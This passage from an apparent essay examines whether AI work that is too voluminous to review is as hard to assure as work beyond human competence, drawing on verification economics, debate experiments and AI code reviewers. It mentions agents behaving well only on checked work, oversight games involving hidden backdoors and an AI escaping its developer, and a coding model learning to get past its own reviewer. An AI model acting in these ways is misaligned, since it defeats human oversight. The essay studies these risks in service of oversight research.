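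That calculation assumes that checking catches all misaligned work and that such work is equally common whether or not anyone checks it. An agent that could predict which work people would check might behave well only on that work.

Using AI to check AI output could make verification cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues distrust this remedy because the agent and the AI auditor are likely to have the same blind spots. If one checker misses 10% of errors, a second whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would miss a tenth of those, letting 1% through. If the second checker has the same blind spots as the first, 10% still get through, although the firm now has two approvals. The cost of verification appears to fall and more work counts as verified, while the quality of the work declines. The model includes a penalty for such correlated errors, but the paper assumes that the penalty is large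 and doesn't estimate it from data.

The model also predicts that people will become worse at verifying. Experts learn their judgement by doing routine work, and it fades without practice. If agents took over half of that work and nothing replaced the practice, the stock of experience in the model would eventually fall by half, and verification would cost twice as much at the same wage. A shortage of reviewing time could then become a shortage of people able to judge the work. Simulated practice might prevent this. Gan (2026) makes a similar prediction in *Execution and Evaluation*, but expects the decline only when today's missing juniors would have become senior, and describes the prediction as untested.

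### How the checked share falls

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also gives a formula for the more immediate effect of cheap production:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κG), up to a maximum of 1

- G is the number of pieces of work that need checking.
- m is the share of the checking that machines can do, however many pieces there are.
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the human time that each piece needs for the rest of the checking.
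- V is the human time available, which is fixed in the short run.

In Gan's example, machines can do 0.2 of the checking, and people have time for half of what remains. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. This could describe an office that receives 1,000 reports a week, each needing two hours of human attention, and has 1,000 hours of staff time. If the number of reports doubles, the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If it grows tenfold, the staff have time for a twentieth of the checking left to them, and the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

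The office could get back to 0.6 by hiring ten times as many people. If staff and the other terms stayed the same, machines would have to do about 58% of the checking instead of 20%. If machines could do all of it, the checked share would stay at 1 at any volume.

Gan describes the result, 0.24, as the fraction of pieces that the office can check, but that figure may be too favourable. On the most natural reading, every report gets the machine's part of the check and only one in 20 also gets the human part. If the machine tests the arithmetic and people judge whether the conclusions follow, 95% of the reports go out without anyone judging their conclusions.

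The formula also shows where the equivalence claim is right. As the volume grows without limit, the human term shrinks towards zero and only m is left. The same happens if the work is too hard for anyone to judge, because then no amount of human time is enough and κ is infinite. In both cases, the assessor can rely only on machine checks. But hiring still helps under a volume gap. At ten times the original volume, doubling the staff raises the checked share from 0.24 to 0.28, while under a competence gap the share would stay at 0.2.

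Overstretched reviewers may spend less time on each piece rather than skip some. Gan looked at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, where the number of reviews has kept pace with submissions at about four per paper since 2021. Reviews have become shorter since their length peaked in 2022, and reviewers have reported less confidence in them. Shorter reviews aren't always worse, but an assessor who only counted reviews per paper would miss both changes.

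### The price of checking an article

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both costs for misinformation. Seven AI models generated false or misleading news articles on 60 topics, and an AI agent with web search checked them. The table gives the average cost per article for four of the models.

| Model that wrote the article | Cost to generate (US cents) | Cost to fact-check (US cents) | Ratio |
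|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |

The cost of fact-checking covers the agent's tokens and its web searches, which cost 2.5 cents each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's articles, searches made up 11.50 of the 17.89 cents per article, or between four and five searches. The figures include no human labour. Paying a person $30 an hour to spend half an hour on an article would cost $15, more than 1,000 times what Claude Sonnet 4.5's article cost to generate. The agent could search only public information, and it found too little evidence to decide some claims.

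These ratios reflect the price of writing more than the difficulty of checking. Across the seven models, the cost of generating an article varied more than thirtyfold, while the cost of checking one varied by about 40%. If Grok-4.1-Fast became ten times cheaper, its ratio would rise from 169 to 1,690, but its articles would be just as hard to check. The ratio helps predict volume, because cheaper articles make it easier to flood a newsroom. But whether the newsroom can check one more article depends on its budget and the cost of the check, which is about 20 cents.

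### How arXiv rationed submissions

arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, depended for years on the effort of writing a paper to keep submissions manageable. Its volunteer moderators check that papers meet basic scholarly standards, but they don't referee the results. As Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained on arXiv's behalf, there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators would restrain the authors who went well above it. AI tools have put that limit in doubt. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support tickets.

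Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions. Boboris called this a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Gault (2026), reporting for 404 Media, quoted the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council as saying that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

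AI also seems to have made each paper slower to check. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day, according to the research institute Data & Society, and good writing was a rough sign of good work. AI can now write polished, citation-filled papers that mean nothing, and a moderator may have to read closely to notice. In Gan's formula, κ rises along with G. If the office in the earlier example received twice as many reports and each took twice as long to check, the checked share would fall from 0.6 to 0.3.

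Submissions kept rising in the cap's first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September. Submissions had grown by an average of 3.7% a month over the previous year, from about 26,000 in September 2025. One month is little evidence, and October's total might have been higher without the cap. But the cap affects only people who would otherwise have submitted more than two papers. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

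Avasthi (2026) objected that the cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time moderators have, rather than how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. A researcher with three good papers in a month has to hold one back, even though someone else can submit two worthless ones. Selecting papers by quality would be fairer, but the moderators don't have time to judge quality.

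### A result that was hard to find and easy to confirm

If the cost of checking is the right dividing line, some work beyond what human experts have managed should still be easy to assure. A cryptographic attack published in July 2026 is a good example. Its target, HAWK, was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find a much better attack on HAWK.

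*Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of cryptographic assumptions, estimates the work needed to recover a Hawk-512 secret key at 2^108 after the attack, down from 2^150. That is about four trillion times less work, but still far too much for any computer. For the smaller Hawk-256, the attack recovered a key in hours on a single server. HAWK computes its public key by multiplying matrices derived from the secret key, so anyone can check a recovered key by repeating the multiplication and comparing the result with the public key, without understanding how the model found the attack.

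The estimate for Hawk-512 depends on a proof that breaking HAWK is no harder than solving a known type of problem at about half the size. The recovered key doesn't confirm that estimate, so experts had to check the proof. The Hacker News (2026) at first found no independent reproduction of the key recovery, but later reported that HAWK's designers had confirmed the attack. The designers withdrew HAWK from the standards process on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published. The checking may have taken longer than a day, because Anthropic's announcement already thanked them for helping to verify the result.

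The attack took little effort to confirm, partly because it showed that HAWK had a weakness. Two years of expert review had failed to settle the opposite claim, that HAWK had no serious weakness. A safety case usually has to support this second kind of claim, which is much harder to check.

Even so, the attack shows that output from a system that outperforms its assessors isn't always hard to assure. Grok-4.1-Fast's articles were the cheapest in VEX-Bench to generate, but they cost about a fifth more to check than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The cost of checking explains both cases better than the system's ability does.

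### What a single cost leaves out

The cost of checking a piece of work depends partly on how much error the assessor can accept. If a random sample of about 300 pieces contains no faults, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of all the pieces are faulty. The same confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are faulty takes a faultless sample of about 30,000. At 17.89 cents per piece, the first sample would cost $54 to check and the second almost $5,400. If a single bad piece would be a disaster, the assessor has to check every piece with great care. Catalini and colleagues' model partly allows for this, since the verification budget can rise with the stakes. But its formula for the cost to verify has no term for tolerated error, so it can't be used to calculate how much the cost rises as well.

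The cost of checking may also recur. A system produces a piece of work once, but every assessor who doesn't trust the others has to check it again. If 1,000 newsrooms each fact-checked the same 1.38-cent article, they would spend $179 in total. They could share one check for 17.89 cents, but if the checker was wrong, they would all make the same mistake. Assurance requires evidence that others can examine, so some repetition is part of its purpose. Repeated checks are affordable when the producer supplies something like HAWK's recovered key, which each new assessor can test for almost nothing. Catalini and colleagues suggest treating the means of verification as a public good, which would spread the cost in other cases.

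The most serious objection is that an expensive check is different from an impossible one. Catalini and colleagues draw this distinction between verification that is "economically prohibitive" and verification that is "structurally impossible", and describe a blind spot where no budget would be enough. But both kinds belong to the runaway risk zone, and in their formula an impossible check is one with an enormous cost. Even a finite cost can be very large. Lermen's automated company would need ten million full-time readers for its output, and at $60,000 each they would cost $600 billion a year.

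For an assessor with a budget of $1 million and a decision due on Friday, that cost might as well be infinite. The cost of checking is therefore a good guide to what someone can assure today, which supports the claim that the two kinds of output are equally hard to assure. It is less useful for working out what would help. Cheaper tools, a larger budget or an order to run fewer agents would all reduce the problem at Lermen's company. If nobody could judge the work of even one of its agents, running fewer would limit the possible harm, but it wouldn't give the assessor any better grounds for approving what was left.

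Checking can also require waiting, which money may not shorten. If a venture-capital investment takes ten years to succeed or fail, hiring more reviewers won't bring the result forward. More experienced reviewers might make a better early guess, but the assessor would have to decide how far to trust it long before anyone could check it.

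## Debate experiments in which the judge has not read the text

Researchers test debate to learn whether people could use it to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They need questions that the judge can't answer alone but whose answers the researchers already know, so they usually give the debaters a long story and keep it from the judge. The debaters then know more than the judge, though they may be no more intelligent. Since the judge could answer the questions after reading the story, these experiments substitute something much closer to a volume gap for a competence gap. The substitution is harmless if the equivalence claim is true, but otherwise the best-known evidence that debate works may not apply to systems smarter than their assessors.

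### Stories that take twenty minutes to read

Many of the experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, most of them science-fiction stories. A question counts as hard if most people got it wrong after 45 seconds with the text but people with unlimited time usually got it right. At 250 words a minute, reading a whole text takes about 20 minutes.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) distinguished technical texts that need expert knowledge from long texts that only need time, and chose to study the long ones. Experienced writers argued for a correct or an incorrect answer and attached one to three excerpts from the story. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to pick an answer with the story open, enough time to read about 375 words of it.

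The workers were most accurate when they saw the excerpts without the arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments. The arguments may have failed to help because neither side had responded to the other, so the team added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, again found no benefit. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts were correct 74.8% of the time, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were correct 72.2% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

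### Hiding the story altogether

Debate first clearly succeeded when judges couldn't open the story at all. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debating team. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software highlighted real quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge decided when to stop and lost points for each extra round.

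The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. The expert had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Before hearing any arguments, judges were almost always close to 50% confident in either answer. They were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, compared with an estimated ceiling of 92.5% after allowing for ambiguous or faulty questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

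The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Michael and colleagues penalised long debates because, with enough rounds, the debaters could quote the entire story and the judge would know as much as they did. Quoting everything would close a volume gap but not a competence gap. A judge who can't follow the equations in a quantum field theory textbook would still have to guess, even if a debater quoted the whole book.

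When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at choosing evidence and at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human did.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, their system generated 16 arguments and a second model picked the most persuasive. The table gives the accuracy of judges who hadn't read the story.

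| Help the judge received | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both human and AI judges by 28 percentage points. An AI judge that had read the story scored 92.5%. More persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying when an opponent can respond.

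However, much of the benefit seems to have come from the quotations. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, AI judges did worse with only the arguments than with both arguments and quotations, and they did best with only the quotations. Parrish's online workers had also done best with excerpts and no arguments. The debaters may have helped mainly by finding the relevant passages in a text the judge hadn't read. That is useful when there is too much output to review, but it shows little about whether the judge could follow reasoning beyond their own ability.

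Some of debate's advantage over consultancy also comes from hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges of trained debaters got 65.7% of the harder questions right, compared with 56.7% after a single consultancy. Judges who read two separate consultancies, one for each answer, got 62.0%. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require the advocates to respond to each other.

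### When the judge lacks skill instead

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four AI models, three of them weaker, judged. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so any gap came from the models' knowledge and skill.

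Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a more demanding test, and its results differed between the two kinds of task. The last column of the table covers the five text-only tasks without a hidden article.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
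|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if debate had no effect. Kenton and colleagues thought that GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the most informative judges, because they were weaker than the debaters but could still follow a debate. They described debate's benefit for these judges as small or absent when the judge had the same information as the debaters. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference.

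The same debaters, using the same method, helped judges who lacked information much more reliably than judges who lacked skill. This is the most direct experimental evidence against the strong form of the equivalence claim. Still, the contrast may partly reflect how well the judges would have done without debate. Almost any relevant information helps a judge who can't see the article, whereas a judge who can see the whole problem may already get many answers right and so have less to gain from debate.

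Every judge did best on the hidden-article tasks when it could read the article. Even the weakest model did better this way than by hearing stronger models argue about the text. So debate was second best to reading, and useful when reading everything would take too long. If the judge has already read everything and still can't answer, reading is no longer an alternative to debate.

Kenton and colleagues also examined 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. Christiano had argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. The sample is small and includes only failures, but it shows that a judge can still choose the wrong side after a debater has pointed out the flaw.

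### How often a weaker overseer succeeds

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees grows. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from a website where people compare the answers of different models. A model rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of these comparisons. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat or see through an opponent, and estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

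| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

A judge who flips a coin is right in 50% of debates, whereas random players almost never win the other three games. The much higher estimate for debate therefore gives little reason to think that a judge could rely on debate across a gap this wide.

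All four figures are extrapolations, because the ratings of the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart, not 400. The figures are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 70% of the time would both work only 49% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps with the highest estimated success, assuming that the trends they had measured would continue.

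This assumption matters a great deal for Backdoor Code. In the games the models actually played, even the strongest attackers did not succeed significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers won more often because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the overseer than those written by weaker attackers.

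The overseers had only short programs or conversations to read, so the volume of output explains little of these results. The results suggest that a difference in ability could defeat an overseer that has read everything. But a 400-point gap isn't necessarily a gap in competence, because an overseer that lost at Backdoor Code might have found the backdoor with more time. The experiment didn't test this.

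### Newer models and better-informed judges

Several experiments from 2026 gave judges the same information as the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model proposed a solution to a programming or visual logic problem. A second copy of the model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with letting the proposer defend its solution unopposed. Unlike the consultants in earlier studies, the proposer always defended an answer it had chosen itself.

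The critic improved the judge's score in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In one of these pairings, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the logic problems and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%. The critic raised the judge's score by 14 points, so the judge got better at recognising whether a solution was correct even though it couldn't solve most of the problems itself.

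The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticisms. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges tended to summarise what it said. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same results, describes a minimum level of ability that judges needed. This fits the idea that the effort of checking matters. If a critic supplies an input that makes a program fail, a judge who couldn't have written the program may still be able to trace that input, but a judge who can't trace it gains only a second opinion.

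The weakest judges may do better with a less adversarial method. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of competing to persuade the judge. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A consensus is easier to follow than a dispute, but it offers less protection against a mistake that both advisers share.

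Human judges also benefited from debate when no text was hidden from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters and recruited 507 people across five experiments. The debates covered scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as "mirror life". Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

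Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. The starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the subject. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

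It isn't clear that these participants faced a competence gap. One question was whether a 1970s US policy had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. A participant could have looked that up. Carro and colleagues chose debaters that score higher than the judges on general tests of ability, but the judges may have lacked facts more than the skill to reason about them.

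The contrast between the two gaps is less sharp in the 2026 results than in Kenton's experiments. Debate can help a judge who lacks skill if the judge can check the points in dispute. Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with the text hidden from the judge, so their results don't show how much of the difference remains.

### Quotations, answers and the size of the text

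The hidden-text experiments are also an imperfect model of a volume gap, because most of them made the judge's task harder in one respect than a real assessor's. Real assessors can usually open any file they want, even if they can't open all of them, but judges in most of these experiments couldn't look at the page before a quotation to see whether the context changed its meaning.

The experiments were easier in another respect, because every quotation was guaranteed to be real. Khan and colleagues warned that without this guarantee, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not find out. An assessor reviewing code can get a similar guarantee by checking the files. But for a claim such as "this model will behave well after deployment", no existing text contains the answer.

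The judges also knew that one of two answers was correct, and the researchers had chosen questions on which careful readers agreed. Someone assessing a new system can't count on either condition, and may face several plausible answers that are all wrong. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions with no agreed answer, and found that models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already favoured. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that debate favours sincere arguments, but a sincere debater can be mistaken, and an experiment without known answers can't show how often judges reach the truth.

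The texts were tiny compared with the output that creates a real volume gap. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the stories were about 5,000 words long and sessions averaged about 1,000 words, so debate reduced the judge's reading roughly fivefold. For Lermen's automated company, the reduction would need to be about 10,000-fold.

Longer texts would also make the debaters' job harder. In 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to make good use of important evidence, even though the story took only 20 minutes to read. An honest debater facing millions of pages might never find the passage that refutes a lie. The amount of text would then be a problem for the debaters as well as the judge, as it is in obfuscated arguments.

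## OpenAI's automated reviewer for code written by AI

Software companies already have a far larger volume gap than the ones in the debate experiments. Programmers submit code as pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues can review before adding them to the shared program. A competent programmer can judge most pull requests, but AI tools now produce more of them than people can read carefully. OpenAI responded by training an AI reviewer and running it on every pull request inside the company.

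### How fast people can review code

The best-known figures on code review are 20 years old and come from a company that sells review software. In 2006 Smart Bear analysed 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco, who had used its product for ten months. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises the resulting advice, which is to review at most 200 to 400 lines at once, at under 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Reviewers found fewer faults per line when the change was larger or when they read faster, and above 1,000 lines an hour they probably weren't looking at the code at all.

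The blogger Conley pointed out that reviewers in the study found faults at a steady rate, which could explain why they found fewer per line in larger changes. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 faults in an hour and then stops. That is 75 faults per 1,000 lines in a 200-line change, but 15 per 1,000 lines in a 1,000-line change. Even so, a reviewer who has only an hour will miss more faults in the larger change.

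Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, support the advice to go slowly. They studied developers who reviewed their own programs, controlling for differences in ability. Those who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the faults. A 1,000-line change would take five hours at that speed, and the reviewer might still miss almost half of its faults.

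### More code and thinner reviews

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

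The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes, which suggests that quality hadn't collapsed. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case for AI because it put no limit on spending on AI tools.

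Open-source AI projects show a similar decline. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human comments per 1,000 changed lines roughly halved between early 2024 and mid-2026, even on code with no trace of AI use. They argue that volume risks overwhelming human oversight long before AI can write anything that experts can't understand. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said they had had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

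### CriticGPT

OpenAI's earlier AI reviewer worked on code that was short but hard to judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. To get known bugs, they paid contractors to add subtle ones to ChatGPT's answers and describe them. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained CriticGPT to write the kind of critique the contractors preferred.

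CriticGPT caught far more of the added bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues thought the human reviewers, who were contractors, did worse mainly because they commented on too few problems. Some also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. For these contractors, part of the problem looks like a competence gap, although a specialist might have found the same bugs easily. Lack of time doesn't explain their results, because they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They could also run the code and typically had five years' experience with Python.

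CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs. People using it wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and made fewer false claims than CriticGPT did by itself. But it could not look at other files in a project, and the team had not investigated bugs spread across many lines.

### What OpenAI's reviewer does

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its AI system for writing software. Most earlier tools saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This reviewer can search the whole repository, meaning all the files in a project, and run code to check for suspected faults. For example, a change that makes a function return prices in pence instead of pounds may look fine by itself but break the invoices produced by another file. With this access, a GPT-5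 model caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results further.

A reviewer's recall is the share of real faults that it finds, and its precision is the share of its comments that are right. OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that keeps raising false alarms. The reviewer should make the comments for which this value is highest:

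P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

- P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong.
- C_saved is the cost avoided by fixing the fault.
- C_verification is the cost of the time a person spends checking the comment.
- C_false alarm is the harm done by a wrong comment, such as an unnecessary change or a loss of trust.

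Suppose the reviewer estimates a 70% chance that it has found a bug that would cost $500. Checking the comment takes $25 of an engineer's time, and a false alarm does $50 of harm. The comment is worth 0.7 × $500 − $25 − 0.3 × $50 = $310, so the reviewer should make it. If the reviewer estimates a 95% chance that it has found a spelling mistake, but fixing the mistake would save only $5, the comment is worth 0.95 × $5 − $25 − 0.05 × $50, or about −$23, so the reviewer should not make the comment.

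This rule suits busy developers but makes an assessor's job harder. If the reviewer sees a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $2,000, the comment is worth −$34, so the reviewer doesn't make it. It would report a 2% chance of a $1 million fault, but only if it recognised how much the fault would cost. When there is no comment, the assessor can't tell whether the reviewer found nothing or suspected a fault but judged it not worth reporting. Teams can tell the reviewer to report more, but it will then raise more false alarms.

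Checking a comment can also take longer than expected. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the same system, Trębacz (2025) recalled several comments that seemed wrong until an hour of investigation showed that Codex was right. Experienced engineers hired to evaluate the reviewer also found it hard to judge comments on code that wasn't theirs. Christiano's argument that flaws are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out may be too optimistic for large programs.

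### Results from everyday use

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. If a person needed 15 minutes to review each one, the same work would take more than 3,000 people working eight-hour days.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. The rate may be lower because the comments were less useful, or because people took less trouble over code they hadn't written. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive.

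These figures measure the quality of the comments, which can be high even when the reviewer misses most faults. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. Google's commercial tool, Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78% of the time but found only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems found about a third, though they used older models and couldn't run the code.

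### Finding known faults on a small budget

Trębacz and colleagues also tested the principle that checking is easier than doing. Writing a correct change may require a wide search, while a reviewer needs only one good reason to reject a faulty one. They collected faults that an earlier review model had flagged in OpenAI's code and people had confirmed, then gave a newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex, different amounts of computation to find them. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious faults. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms.

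However, as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on human-written code. Codex's mistakes may be harder to find, or the reviewer may share the weaknesses that caused them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would make review on a small budget less reliable as AI writes more of the code.

The test also included only known faults. Suppose a program has 100 faults, 60 of them known, and the reviewer finds 48 of the known faults and none of the others. Its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall is 48%. The known faults may also be unusually easy for an AI reviewer to find, since an earlier model had found them. The experiment is good evidence that AI can find known faults again with little effort. A safety case would need an estimate of the effort required to show that no serious faults remain, which the experiment didn't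 measure.

### What AI reviewers miss

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a later benchmark of 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged and overlooked the other half, which people found only afterwards. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the caught bugs and 64.2% of the overlooked ones in its top five comments, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Its overall rate was 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier.

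The agents did worse on larger changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on two very large private repositories. Some agents relied on misleading descriptions of a change, and even the best agent ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps.

Yang and colleagues estimated that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, since human reviewers had caught half of them and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half. The estimate assumes that people would keep finding the same bugs when an AI reviewer was also checking. If people stopped reviewing, the figure would fall to 71.9%.

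With short, self-contained code, AI reviewers seem more prone to reject correct code than to miss bugs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve models reviewed correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The bugs aren't comparable with those in Yang's benchmark, and a model that rejects nearly everything will miss little. Still, the contrast suggests that AI reviewers have trouble with volume too, and miss more when they have to find the relevant facts in a large repository.

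Using several AI reviewers may help. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports that an engineer ran four of them on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places in the code, of which 93.4% were flagged by just one tool and none by all four. Osmani therefore recommends combining different tools. The lack of overlap also suggests that each tool misses a great deal, unless many of the flags were false or trivial.

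### When the writer and the reviewer are the same model

OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it, so the reviewer may overlook a mistake for the same reason the writer made it. Catalini and colleagues warned about such correlated errors. The model could also learn to write code that gets past its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues said there was no clean way to measure this directly. They compared how often the reviewer raised useful issues on Codex's code and on human-written code, and concluded that it was similarly effective on both. But if Codex became better at writing faulty code that passes review, the number of comments would fall, just as it would if the code improved.

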